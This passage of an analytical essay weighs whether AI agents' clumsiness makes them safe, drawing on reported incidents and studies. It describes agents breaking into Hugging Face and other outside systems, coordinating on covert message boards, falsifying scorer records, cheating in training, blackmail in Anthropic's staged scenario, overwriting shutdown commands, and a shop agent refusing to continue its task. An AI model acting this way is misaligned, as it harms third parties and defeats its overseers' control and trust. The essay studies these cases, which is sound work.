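AISI's agents had less reason than OpenAI's to think they were breaking a rule. AISI had given them internet access on purpose and switched off the filters against hacking. It had not told them what they were forbidden to do online, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out. AISI is also unsure when the agents understood their targets were real. A faulty prompt had led some agents to believe their challenge had no permitted solution, but others misbehaved even when they had everything needed for the intended solution.

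Irregular, a testing firm involved in similar cases with models from Google and Meta, responded that more capable models need more carefully controlled test environments (quoted in Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*). That is good advice for testers, but it doesn't explain why the models behaved as they did once the controls failed.

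### Skilled and clumsy at once

These cases contradict part of the clumsiness argument's first premise, that AI systems lose track of long tasks and stop at obstacles. OpenAI's agents found weaknesses that the software's makers did not know about, and kept projects going for days by handing over their notes when a run was ending.

The agents also made serious mistakes. They misunderstood how OpenAI would score them, so the attack could not improve their results. They confidently predicted when their machines would restart and were wrong. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and took their silence as consent. Agents overwrote one another's work and complained about it on the board. AISI's misbehaving agents did no better. A reader commenting on Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) noted that Mythos 5 never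 completed its challenge in any run where it took unsanctioned action. The reader attributed this partly to people being vigilant and partly to the model running out of its allowance of text.

The agents pursued the intermediate goal of getting into Hugging Face efficiently enough to succeed, though they were badly wrong about whether it would help them. This counts against the second premise of the sceptic's argument, that a system that blunders does not pursue any goal efficiently. Without that premise, the blunders a sceptic might cite as support are not reassuring. If the agents had understood the scorer better, they would have had no reason to attack, so their clumsiness was part of the cause of the harm.

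The incidents are weaker evidence against the claim that present systems could not carry out a catastrophe. Hugging Face shut the agents out, and a single careful maintainer stopped AISI's most persistent one. Breaking into a company's systems for three days is much easier than defeating all human opposition.

### A means to an end, or badly run tests?

People who worry about alignment can point out that the agents had an ordinary task and sought access, login details and influence over their scorer because these seemed useful for it. Instrumental convergence predicts this behaviour without assuming malice. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped reasoning about their own exercises and were gathering whatever might be useful to the group. Omohundro's chess robot, which breaks into other machines, now seems less far-fetched. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Cotra, writing in a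 personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, agrees and adds that it might be the last warning people get.

An essay in the Breakthrough Journal makes the most developed case for the opposite reading. Its two authors have spent much of their careers disputing predictions of environmental catastrophe, and they disclaim any special knowledge of AI. They see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. In their view, the agents repeated tactics that training had rewarded, and OpenAI then made matters worse with impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing budgets, a poorly secured test environment and disabled safeguards.

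OpenAI's findings support much of this. The company had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy it and received a reward. Such cheating became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the model. The agents had also been leaving each other unauthorised notes since May.

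Security was poor too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) both emphasise the missed warnings. A team at OpenAI noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, which they decided could continue. OpenAI monitored chains of thought elsewhere but not on these tests. It says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In the AISI case, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) holds the people responsible, writing that it was the institute that "accidentally attacked other companies".

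Pinsent Masons also reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt. That seems unlikely, because Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. AISI has no commercial motive for a stunt, since it is a government body and doesn't sell models.

The best reply to the Breakthrough Journal essay is that its explanation describes an alignment problem. OpenAI rewarded results, and the model learned unintended ways of getting them, as the boat in CoastRunners did. Knowing where the tactics came from may help to remove them, but they still went against what the designers wanted. This reply doesn't depend on the model having volition, because on Dung's account, attributing goals to a system only has to help people predict what it will do.

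The essay also calls misalignment an incoherent concept, because people apply it both to a model that follows instructions to make a bioweapon and to one that ignores instructions and hacks a website. The narrow definition covers both cases consistently, because the designers wanted neither. The essay makes a stronger point when it says that people disagree about which values a machine should serve, but OpenAI's staff didn't have to settle that disagreement to know that its agents shouldn't break into Hugging Face's systems.

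OpenAI's hundredfold reduction gives sceptics a stronger answer. If ordinary instructions and product software remove most of the behaviour, ordinary engineering seems able to manage the danger. The essay compares the tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft to extremes to find out where it fails. According to the essay, there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards, and every known high-profile case happened in testing.

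The comparison with test flights is a good one, but test flights do not normally damage other people's property, and these agents broke into outside systems. Companies also run their newest models internally before adding product safeguards, so the conditions of these tests will recur. Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough at this scale, because it would still leave seven of the 700 attackers. Seven agents might never have found one another, but a single agent was enough to start the message board.

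The two readings conflict less than their supporters suggest. CyberScoop reports OpenAI's conclusion that this was a failure of alignment as much as of security, and the evidence fits that. Either a better-secured system or a model that stayed within its task would alone have prevented the break-in. It is still unclear how much of the behaviour came from training mistakes that a company can easily avoid. Most of AISI's cases involved another company's model, which is some evidence against blaming OpenAI's mistakes alone. But if AI companies all reward success on difficult tasks similarly, their models may have picked up the same habits for the same reason.

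### How closely the agents resemble the paperclip maximiser

| Feature of the paperclip maximiser | What the reports document | Match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A single fixed goal | Agents drifted from their own exercise into work for the group, and took on aims from one another's messages | No |
| Planning | One agent gave out hundreds of assignments over several days, all directed at passing the test | Partly |
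| Gaining access as a means | Agents collected login details and control of servers, sometimes with no particular use in mind | Yes |
| Disregard of instructions | OpenAI's agents ignored an explicit rule about how to get the flag, while AISI's had no rule about conduct online | Yes at OpenAI, unclear at AISI |
| Concealment | At least 20% of the OpenAI agents studied showed interest in falsifying their records, and about 7% did so in small trials. Their target was the scorer, but one AISI agent deceived people | Yes, though seldom aimed at people |
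| Resistance to being stopped | No agent is known to have fought a shutdown | Not documented |

The first row matters most for the argument because its agents were suggestible, whereas nobody could talk a paperclip maximiser into a different goal. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not cover this. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead as though it had permission. One agent noted in its reasoning that it had started with a hacking exercise and had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary".

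Agents whose aims shift so easily have no obvious reason to keep expanding once the test is over, which is somewhat reassuring. But a group of agents can do persistent harm without any member having a fixed goal, so showing that a model is not a maximiser does not rule out this danger.

There is less evidence about how the agents respond to shutdown. Many of them, including all eleven of the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended their runs. When Hugging Face cut off access the next day, one of the remaining agents decided to wait in case the service recovered. OpenAI began closing down the ExploitGym runs after the alert on 19 July, and stopped all use of the research model on 25 July. Neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators describe an agent trying to prevent this. But the agents may have had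 no warning, so the lack of reported resistance does not show that they would have accepted a shutdown.

When OpenAI rebuilt its software store in early July, it erased an earlier message board, but within days new agents found another way to communicate. They were getting round a restriction rather than protecting their own existence. Some agents gave up their own runs to help the group, either by trying experiments that would probably make them fail their exercise or by submitting early so that others could learn about the scorer. One agent still had a very large budget left and hesitated. After others urged it on, it wrote "Sacrifice rational", having concluded that its own chances were already close to nothing.

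In Bostrom's argument, an agent has a reason to survive only if its survival serves its goal. An agent that thinks its own exercise is lost may serve the goal better by helping hundreds of others, so this behaviour doesn't contradict the prediction that agents will try to survive. To find out whether such agents resist being stopped, researchers would have to warn one that its run was about to end while it still expected to succeed, and give it a way to keep the run going.

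## Experiments on whether errors grow more random or more consistent

Most of the agents on OpenAI's message board made the same bad decision to join the attack on Hugging Face. AI systems can also fail in a different way each time they run. The distinction matters because a paperclip maximiser's failures would all serve its one goal. If errors become more random as AI systems improve, a sceptic can argue that improvement makes them less like a paperclip maximiser, which is a stronger argument than pointing out that current systems make mistakes.

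### The hot mess hypothesis

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), an AI researcher then at Google, argued that the fear of a misaligned superintelligence relies on the untested assumption that it would be "supercoherent", meaning that it would pursue a well-defined goal far more consistently than any person or organisation does. Yet humans, who seem to be the most intelligent creatures, sabotage their own plans and keep changing their aims. He proposed the "hot mess" hypothesis, that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

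To test it, he recruited 14 acquaintances with research experience in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, famous people and institutions. Five people ranked the 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He explained coherence as how well a single fixed goal would account for the entity's behaviour. He did not tell them the hypothesis, and nobody did both rankings.

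Among living creatures, organisations and machine learning models alike, those that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. The models also ranked much lower for coherence than living creatures of the same estimated intelligence.

These rankings are only impressions. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the coherence question differently. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot experiment and suggested that a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because people understand less of what it is doing. Jakub, in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, found the arguments reasonable but too weak to support the conclusions.

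Even if the hypothesis is true, a less coherent system could be more dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein points out that a system's effectiveness is roughly its capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. If capability rises from 10 to 100 while the coherent share falls from 80% to 30%, effectiveness rises from 8 to 30. He expected incoherent AI to cause the kind of harm that industrial accidents and misinformation do, but thought this harm less likely to surprise people because they would notice the incoherence at every stage of development. A critic in an online discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* was therefore unfair to restate his argument as implying that more powerful agents can never harm weaker ones. Sohl-Dickstein also wrote that nobody should take his post as an argument against alignment work.

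### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the impressions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein, who had moved to Anthropic, was one of the authors. They gave AI models the same question many times and divided the error into a part that repeats and a part that varies:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

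Bias is the distance between the right answer and the model's average answer. Variance is the average squared distance between the individual answers and that average. Error-incoherence is 0 if the model makes the same error every time, and 1 if its errors cancel out on average.

Suppose the right answer is a number. A model that is always 3 too high has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 0, so its error-incoherence is 0. Another model is 3 too high half the time and 3 too low the other half. It is right on average, so its squared bias is 0, its variance is 9 and its error-incoherence is 1. The total error is 9 in both cases.

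For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues asked the leading models for the probability that each option was correct. They measured the gaps between sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Under this measure, the error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. The model's average is the geometric mean of its probabilities across attempts, rescaled so that they add up to 1. If a model facing two options gives the right one a probability of 80% in half of its attempts and 20% in the rest, its average is 50%. Its mean error is 0.916, of which 0.693 is bias and 0.223 is variance, so its error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is 0.24.

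A model that said 50% every time would have the same bias and no variance. By this measure, then, a steady admission of ignorance counts as bias, although Hägele and colleagues introduce bias as the sign of a system that consistently pursues the wrong goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that bias from a lack of ability is different from bias that reflects what a system is inclined to do. Either kind of failure can be consistent or random:

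| | Same error each time | Different error each time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Capability failure** | A chatbot always gives the year in which its training text ended | A chatbot guesses a new date whenever someone asks for the same birthday |
| **Alignment failure** | The boat circles in the lagoon in every race | A coding agent cheats in some attempts and does the work in others |

RobertM's main complaint is that the measure does not match the ordinary meaning of "incoherent". Suppose an old model has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 4, while a new model has a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.9. The total error falls from 8 to 1, and the new model's answers are closer to the target on average and less scattered. But error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9, because bias fell faster than variance. In RobertM's own example, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001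 scores as highly incoherent, and RobertM asks why that should reassure anyone about its goals. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question scores as perfectly coherent.

One of the paper's authors replied that high variance and low bias would still be much better. If such a model pursued a goal that nobody had trained it to pursue, the goal would at least differ from one run to the next. A commenter on RobertM's post objected that the best strategy in many games is to be unpredictable, so even a perfect rock-paper-scissors player would show high variance.

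### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes. They took at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included GPQA, which tests graduate-level science; MMLU, which tests general knowledge; and SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs real software and automated tests check the result. They also used a questionnaire that included questions such as whether a model would accept being disconnected.

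Their most robust finding is that error-incoherence rises with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions an agent takes. They found this with every model and every kind of task. In one extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers to a question about disconnection in almost every attempt.

Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain this pattern. To control for it, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each GPQA question into those with more and those with less reasoning than the median. They did the same for the number of actions on SWE-bench. The longer attempts were about as successful as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably more random.

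Critics say this still doesn't settle the cause. A question may have one answer with a short defence and three others that seem plausible only after a long argument. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers with any model, because of the question itself. A model might also reason for longer when it is uncertain, and that uncertainty could explain both the longer reasoning and the more varied answers.

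Testing whether longer reasoning itself makes errors more random requires changing its length. Hägele and colleagues came close to this by raising the models' reasoning budgets, a setting that lets a model think for longer before it answers. Accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suspect that a larger budget gives a model more chance to go back and correct itself. Since raising the budget did not generally make errors more random, unusually long reasoning may be more a symptom of whatever makes errors random than a cause of it.

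Another objection is that the measure combines three kinds of failure that need different remedies. An agent may notice a warning early in a task and lose track of it thousands of words later. It may never look for the warning, though one question would have revealed it. Or it may take everything into account and still choose wrongly. The critic who raised this expects the first failure to cause most of the incoherence in long tasks, and suggests repeating the warning just before the decision to see whether the agent then acts on it. Until somebody tries this on these tasks, calling the errors "random" describes their pattern without explaining why they occur.

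### Larger models

The results for model size are much less clear. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights on MMLU, and grouped the questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest model reasoned about each one. Larger models did better in every group, and on easy questions their errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, although this trend was noisy. As models grew, bias fell at a similar rate for easy and hard questions, but variance fell much more slowly for the hard ones.

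The results were similar on GPQA and with two other model families, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. However, Llama 3's error-incoherence on the hardest MMLU questions did not rise with model size. Across these tests, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

RobertM accuses the paper of selective emphasis. Its abstract mentions that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings", but in RobertM's reading, increasing model size usually made no difference or made errors more consistent. With Gemma 3 on MMLU and GPQA, for example, error-incoherence fell in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest group. RobertM's original criticism was stronger, but RobertM corrected it after a commenter, David Johnston, pointed out that some comparisons went the other way or showed no clear direction.

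One co-author answered that the balance depends on how much weight each experiment gets, and that two of the three main comparisons showed more capable systems making more incoherent errors. But those two are the 2023 survey and an artificial task, and the results for language models themselves are mixed. The data fit Hägele and colleagues' more cautious claim that making models larger does not reliably make their errors more consistent.

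### An artificial optimiser

For the artificial task, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to copy a program that moves downhill to the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl. The bowl curves 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another, which makes the lowest point harder to reach. The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million weights. After training, each network took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points.

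Bias fell much faster than variance as the networks grew. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right goal before they learned to pursue it reliably. If AI systems in general learn in this order, a paperclip maximiser, which pursues the wrong goal with great skill, becomes less likely.

The networks always took their most probable step, so a network that started twice from the same point would have followed the same path both times. All the variance therefore comes from differences between starting points, unlike the variance measured in the language models. If the starting points surround the bottom evenly, a network that always stops slightly short of the bottom will finish at points scattered evenly around it. The average of those finishing points is the bottom, so the network's consistent error counts as variance and its bias is close to zero.

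RobertM calls the experiment approximately no evidence about superintelligence, because the small networks missed the bottom through lack of skill, not because they had a different goal. Johnston replied that RobertM had not engaged with the key result. He argued that a system with strong general skill and a wrong goal should fail consistently, because it could work out what served that goal and would do it. Johnston therefore counts high variance as evidence, though extremely weak, against the theory that AI systems become capable faster than they acquire good goals.

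Johnston is right about which way the evidence points. But every example in the training data led to the correct place, so the networks had no wrong aim to learn, unlike in the boat race, where training rewarded circling.

Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model moves through an enormous space of possible states as it writes, and hardly any systems that move through such a space optimise a fixed goal. Such optimisers have "measure zero", which means that a system drawn at random would have no chance of being one. RobertM answers this in a post with a passage by the language model Claude Opus 4.5. According to the passage, systems that write grammatical English also have measure zero, but developers build them anyway because training is nothing like a random draw. The same reply applies to arguments that treat an AI's goal as a random draw.

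Their other reason is more convincing. Small random errors add up over a series of actions unless something corrects them. An agent in the real world often can't undo an action, so later steps start from the results of earlier mistakes.

### Averaging away the randomness

Averaging several attempts should reduce random errors. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias stayed the same.

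For example, a model with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 4 has a total error of 5 and an error-incoherence of 0.8. Averaging 16 attempts reduces the variance to 0.25, the total error to 1.25 and the error-incoherence to 0.2. The remaining error is mostly bias, which averaging cannot remove.

This limits how much comfort a sceptic can take from random errors, because removing the randomness from a system with a slightly wrong goal would make it pursue that goal more dependably. Averaging is a general remedy for random errors, and companies have strong commercial reasons to use it because customers want reliable products. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is impractical for an agent that acts in the world, since an action such as deleting a database can't be repeated and averaged. But they expect other ways of correcting errors to reduce error-incoherence too.

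### When the training goal is wrong

The tasks in the experiment have right answers, such as the correct option or a program that passes its tests. Hägele and colleagues believe the goals they measured against were close to the intended ones. But many of the failures that worry alignment researchers begin with the wrong training goal.

To describe such cases, they divide bias into the average gap between the model's behaviour and its training goal, and the gap between that goal and what the designers intended. As models become more capable, the first gap and the variance may both shrink towards zero. The second gap does not change with capability, and they worry that it would come to make up most of the error.

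Suppose a training goal is off by 1 and the model meets that goal on average, so the squared bias is 1. With a variance of 4, error-incoherence is 4/5, or 0.8. If a better model reduces the variance to 0.01, error-incoherence falls to 0.01/1.01, or about 0.01. Nearly all the remaining error then comes from consistently pursuing the wrong thing, as with the boat in CoastRunners.

Hägele and colleagues therefore conclude that research on reward hacking and badly specified goals has become relatively more important. Sceptics who cite the paper against alignment work in general overlook this conclusion. The results address a narrower fear, that a system will consistently pursue a goal nobody trained it to pursue.

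### What the authors changed

In a comment on RobertM's post, one of the paper's authors agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for alignment, especially the alignment of superintelligence. The author also regretted using the word "coherence", since it can refer to how few errors a model makes or to whether the errors within a single attempt fit together, neither of which the study measured.

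The later version of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence" in most places, but the abstract published by the machine learning conference ICLR keeps the older word. Hägele and colleagues also revised their blog post about the paper. One heading, quoted by RobertM from the original post, read "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence". It now reads "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent", which is much closer to what they measured. They now call the results "a piece of evidence", rather than "evidence", that future failures may resemble industrial accidents. The revised post also lists the method's limitations, including how little it reveals about hidden goals.

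One author apologised for the blog post, which the team had written more hastily than the paper, but rejected RobertM's reading of the paper. The later version still concludes that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail in inconsistent ways that serve no stable goal.

### What this means for the clumsiness argument

The experiment gives some support to sceptics who see a language model as a bundle of habits. When these models failed at long tasks, they often failed differently each time, and larger models did not reliably fail more consistently. These results do not fit the simple view that every increase in intelligence brings a system closer to a maximiser.

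Exam questions, however, are a poor way to detect a wrong goal. A paperclip maximiser taking a chemistry test would probably try to pass, and its mistakes could be as random as those of a system with good goals, so their randomness is no evidence about its goals. RobertM makes the related point that systems hiding their goals would look friendly for as long as somebody was measuring them. The safety questionnaire is more relevant, but it records models' descriptions of themselves.

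The measure is also misleading for rare misbehaviour. Suppose an agent sabotages its task in a share *p* of attempts, when it should never do so. If each attempt is scored 1 for sabotage and 0 otherwise, the squared bias is *p*² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The total error is *p*, so error-incoherence is 1 − *p*. Because this depends only on how often the agent misbehaves, an agent that sabotages one attempt in a hundred has an error-incoherence of 0.99, even if it plans every act of sabotage carefully and always for the same purpose.

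By the same formula, the agents that had been on OpenAI's message board for at least four hours would score below 0.1, because over 90% of them joined the attack. This figure is only an illustration, because the agents persuaded one another and so were not independent attempts at one task. Still, their behaviour shows that long and muddled work can end in a highly consistent failure. The agents were also newer than the models in the experiment, which were at the frontier in the summer of 2025.

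A system that behaves inconsistently between attempts can still pursue a goal within one attempt. An agent might adopt a different bad aim each time it starts, then work towards it for days. As agents take on longer tasks, they have more time to do damage in a single attempt.

A commenter on RobertM's post grants that more capable minds may well be less coherent in some sense, and that a nematode, a tiny worm, may be more coherent than a human, but argues that an orca would be much safer beside nematodes than humans. To test whether a capable AI system is dangerous in the way humans are to orcas, researchers could give it a task with a forbidden shortcut, run it many times in isolation, and check whether the attempts that go wrong serve the same purpose.

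## Experiments on whether language models behave like maximisers

In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) found no public example of a misaligned AI system seeking power. One researcher she interviewed suspected that the systems of the time did not pursue goals consistently enough to do so. Researchers have since looked for traits of a maximiser in language models, such as a consistent ranking of outcomes and a willingness to break rules for a higher score.

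### Consistent preferences

A maximiser has to rank outcomes without contradicting itself. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether 23 language models do this. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and made each model choose between two at a time. They presented each pair in both orders, since a model may favour whichever option comes first.

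A model that prefers x to y, y to z and z to x has inconsistent preferences. If it chose at random in each of the three comparisons, it would produce such a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible results are cycles. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

Mazeika and colleagues then gave each outcome a score that varies around an average μ with variance σ². The probability that a model picks x over y is

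P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two averages are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x about 84% of the time. The larger the model, the better these scores predicted its choices. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its possible results, as a maximiser of expected utility would.

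Another test looked for signs that models value some things as means to others. In each of 20 small scenarios, two starting situations could each lead to either of two endings, but with different probabilities. For instance, one start might give a 70% chance of the good ending and the other a 20% chance. In larger models, the value placed on a start more closely matched the value of the endings it was likely to lead to. The effect disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, which suggests that it depended on the models' grasp of cause and effect.

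These results count against the view that a language model is a bundle of unrelated habits, but they don't show that it is a maximiser. A maximiser would always choose its top-scoring option, but when the largest models were asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, they named theirs just over 60% of the time.

The models' preferences also differ from a paperclip maximiser's in how they change with quantity. When Mazeika and colleagues varied the quantity *N* of a good, the preference scores often closely followed the curve *a* ln *N* + *b*. On that curve, going from 10 to 20 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. A paperclip maximiser values its thousandth paperclip as much as its first, whereas a system with diminishing returns has more and more reason to pursue other things as it accumulates a good.

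Consistent answers could also come from imitation. People who write about money, pets and wars mostly agree about which are good to have, so a model that has absorbed their views will rank these things consistently. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more similar preferences, and suspect that shared training text is the cause. Larger models also discounted future money as people typically do, steeply at first and then more gently.

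Some of the preferences are probably ones no developer wanted. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The results on power were more reassuring. Larger models chose against outcomes that gave them power by force, and their moderate preference for other kinds of power did not increase with model size.

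Larger models also gave lower scores to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, especially their strongest ones. This resembles the goal preservation on Bostrom's list, but Mazeika and colleagues say it does not show that present models actively resist being changed. The models were only choosing "A" or "B" on a questionnaire, and their choices had no consequences for them. Mazeika and colleagues also shifted a model's preferences towards those of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new scenarios, so if these preferences are values, developers can still alter them.

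### Knowing when to stop

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested language models over many steps to check the common assumption that runaway maximising is mainly a danger of reinforcement learning and less of a risk for language models. The papers they cite for this assumption include *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* by He and colleagues (2025), which examines whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals.

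Two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, played four number games of 100 steps, with ten trials per model. At each step the model received the current levels and the full history of moves and rewards, and it answered with one or two whole numbers.

In the simplest game, the model has to keep a bodily level near its target by choosing how much to eat. The level also changes at random, by anything from −5 to +3. Each unit eaten earns a point, but once the level is more than 10 away from the target, the model loses ten points for every unit of distance. Both models mostly did this well.

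With two such levels to manage, both models sometimes kept raising one of them without limit. In one trial, GPT-4o mini played sensibly for a few steps and then began consuming too much on the second level. The amounts later grew steadily, from 15 units at a time to 20, 25, 30 and eventually 325. The level finished almost 11,000 above its target of 100. Under the game's formula, the 325-unit move earned 325 points and incurred a penalty of about 110,000.

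Another game let the model harvest ten units a step and divide them between two totals, with diminishing returns on each. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided the units fairly evenly at first but soon gave all ten to the first total, which rose to 1,076 while the second stayed at 154. The whole harvest earned about 254 points under the game's formulas, while an even split would have earned about 337. The game also penalised imbalance, and this penalty had reached 460 points a step by the end. Adding a sentence to the instructions saying that balance earns a higher score improved the results, but the failures still occurred.

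Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that these failures systematically resemble runaway optimisers. The resemblance is real but may be superficial. A system that was maximising its reward would have stopped, because carrying on was disastrous according to the scores it could see. The boat in CoastRunners circled because circling earned points, whereas Pihlakas and Kuriakose designed their games so that cheating gained nothing.

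GPT-4o mini also erred in the opposite direction. In a game about harvesting a crop that regrows, it let the stock reach its maximum of 20 units. It could then have taken 5 units at every step indefinitely, because the crop would have grown back each time. Instead, it kept cycling through harvests of 2, 3 and 4 units.

One of their hypotheses, which would explain both errors, is that the model had stopped responding to the game and was continuing the pattern of its own earlier moves. Language models continue patterns, and the obvious next number after 15, 20, 25 is 30, just as 4 follows 2, 3. They also suggest that training may simply add different rewards together, which can favour putting everything into one objective, or that models fall back on "more is better" when unsure.

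Hiding the history from the model would help to decide between these explanations, because a model can play the games well from the current numbers alone. If the escalation then stopped, habit would be the likely cause.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose leave open whether the failures are ones of capability or alignment. A failure of capability seems more likely, because the models did badly on every measure they had been given. If a firm's stock-control agent failed in the same way, the firm would have a warehouse full of unwanted goods whichever explanation was right. It is hard to say how often to expect such failures, because the paper illustrates them with selected trials and gives no overall rates, though the raw records are public.

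### Shopkeepers

Profit is a natural substitute for paperclips, since a business can always make more of it. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The instructions, which Willison's *Project Vend* reproduces in part, told the agent to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

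The shop lost money. The Decoder reports that the agent sold goods below cost and gave discounts. For amusement, Anthropic's staff talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Unlike the paperclip maximiser, this agent could easily be persuaded to act against its goal.

Andon Labs had already built a simulated version, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which gave each agent $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent had to find suppliers, order by email, set prices and keep the machine stocked, for up to 2,000 messages. Its score was its final net worth, including unsold goods. Each model had five runs, and one person did the task once, for five hours, as a comparison.

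| Shopkeeper | Average final net worth | Worst run | Share of the run before sales stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked its stock and identified that it sold more at weekends. But every model had runs that collapsed, usually over something trivial. An agent would try to restock on the morning an order was due, before the goods had arrived. When this failed, it turned to something unrelated instead of checking again later.

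In one such run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed although it still had $476, reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime, and replied to every reminder to continue that the business was dead. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with legal destruction and demanded payment within one second over goods that the supplier had in fact delivered.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet went on selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled up, so full memories do not explain the collapses. The agents also did little to pursue profit. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee for GPT-4o mini, sales did not rise and the agent tended to get stuck waiting for the next day, whereas a maximiser would keep selling even with no fee to pay.

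This is some of the best evidence for the clumsiness argument, but it comes from agents that did the job badly, for example by forgetting deliveries, so it cannot show whether a competent agent would cheat its customers. *AutoVend* (2026) describes how Andon Labs has since extended the simulation to a full year and added an Arena in which several agents compete. Even so, *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) found only limited evidence in April 2026 that agents could support themselves economically over long periods.

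### Staged conflicts

Researchers can partly avoid the problem of incompetence by making the harmful act easy. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic had models act as assistants pursuing an objective for a company. An employee stood in the way, and emails the models could read revealed that the employee was having an affair. Anthropic reported that models sometimes used the affair to blackmail the employee.

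Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, use this study as an example of what is wrong with much similar research. They point out that, by Anthropic's account, the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. They argue that the study shows models can produce such behaviour but gives little evidence of how often they would do so in a less contrived situation.

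Summerfield and colleagues compare the field to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The researchers were fond of their animals and collected impressive anecdotes, such as one about a chimpanzee who signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield and colleagues worry that a researcher who writes an elaborate story with one dramatic way out is doing something similar.

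Summerfield and colleagues also ask for control conditions. In a test by Palisade Research, models worked through maths problems until they were told to shut down, and some overwrote the shutdown command, which sounds like Russell's coffee robot. Summerfield and colleagues reply that a model told both to solve as many problems as possible and to shut down has two conflicting instructions. A model told to recommend one dessert and also that another was better might waver between them, which would not be alarming. This is a fair explanation of some cases, but the dessert comparison doesn't cover the models that overwrote the command even after they were explicitly told not to.

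Finally, they object to words such as "willing" and "pretending". They compare a language model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster on stage is not evidence of how the actor behaves at home. The comparison is less reassuring when the model is an agent with tools, because an agent that plays a blackmailer in a real company's inbox sends real emails.

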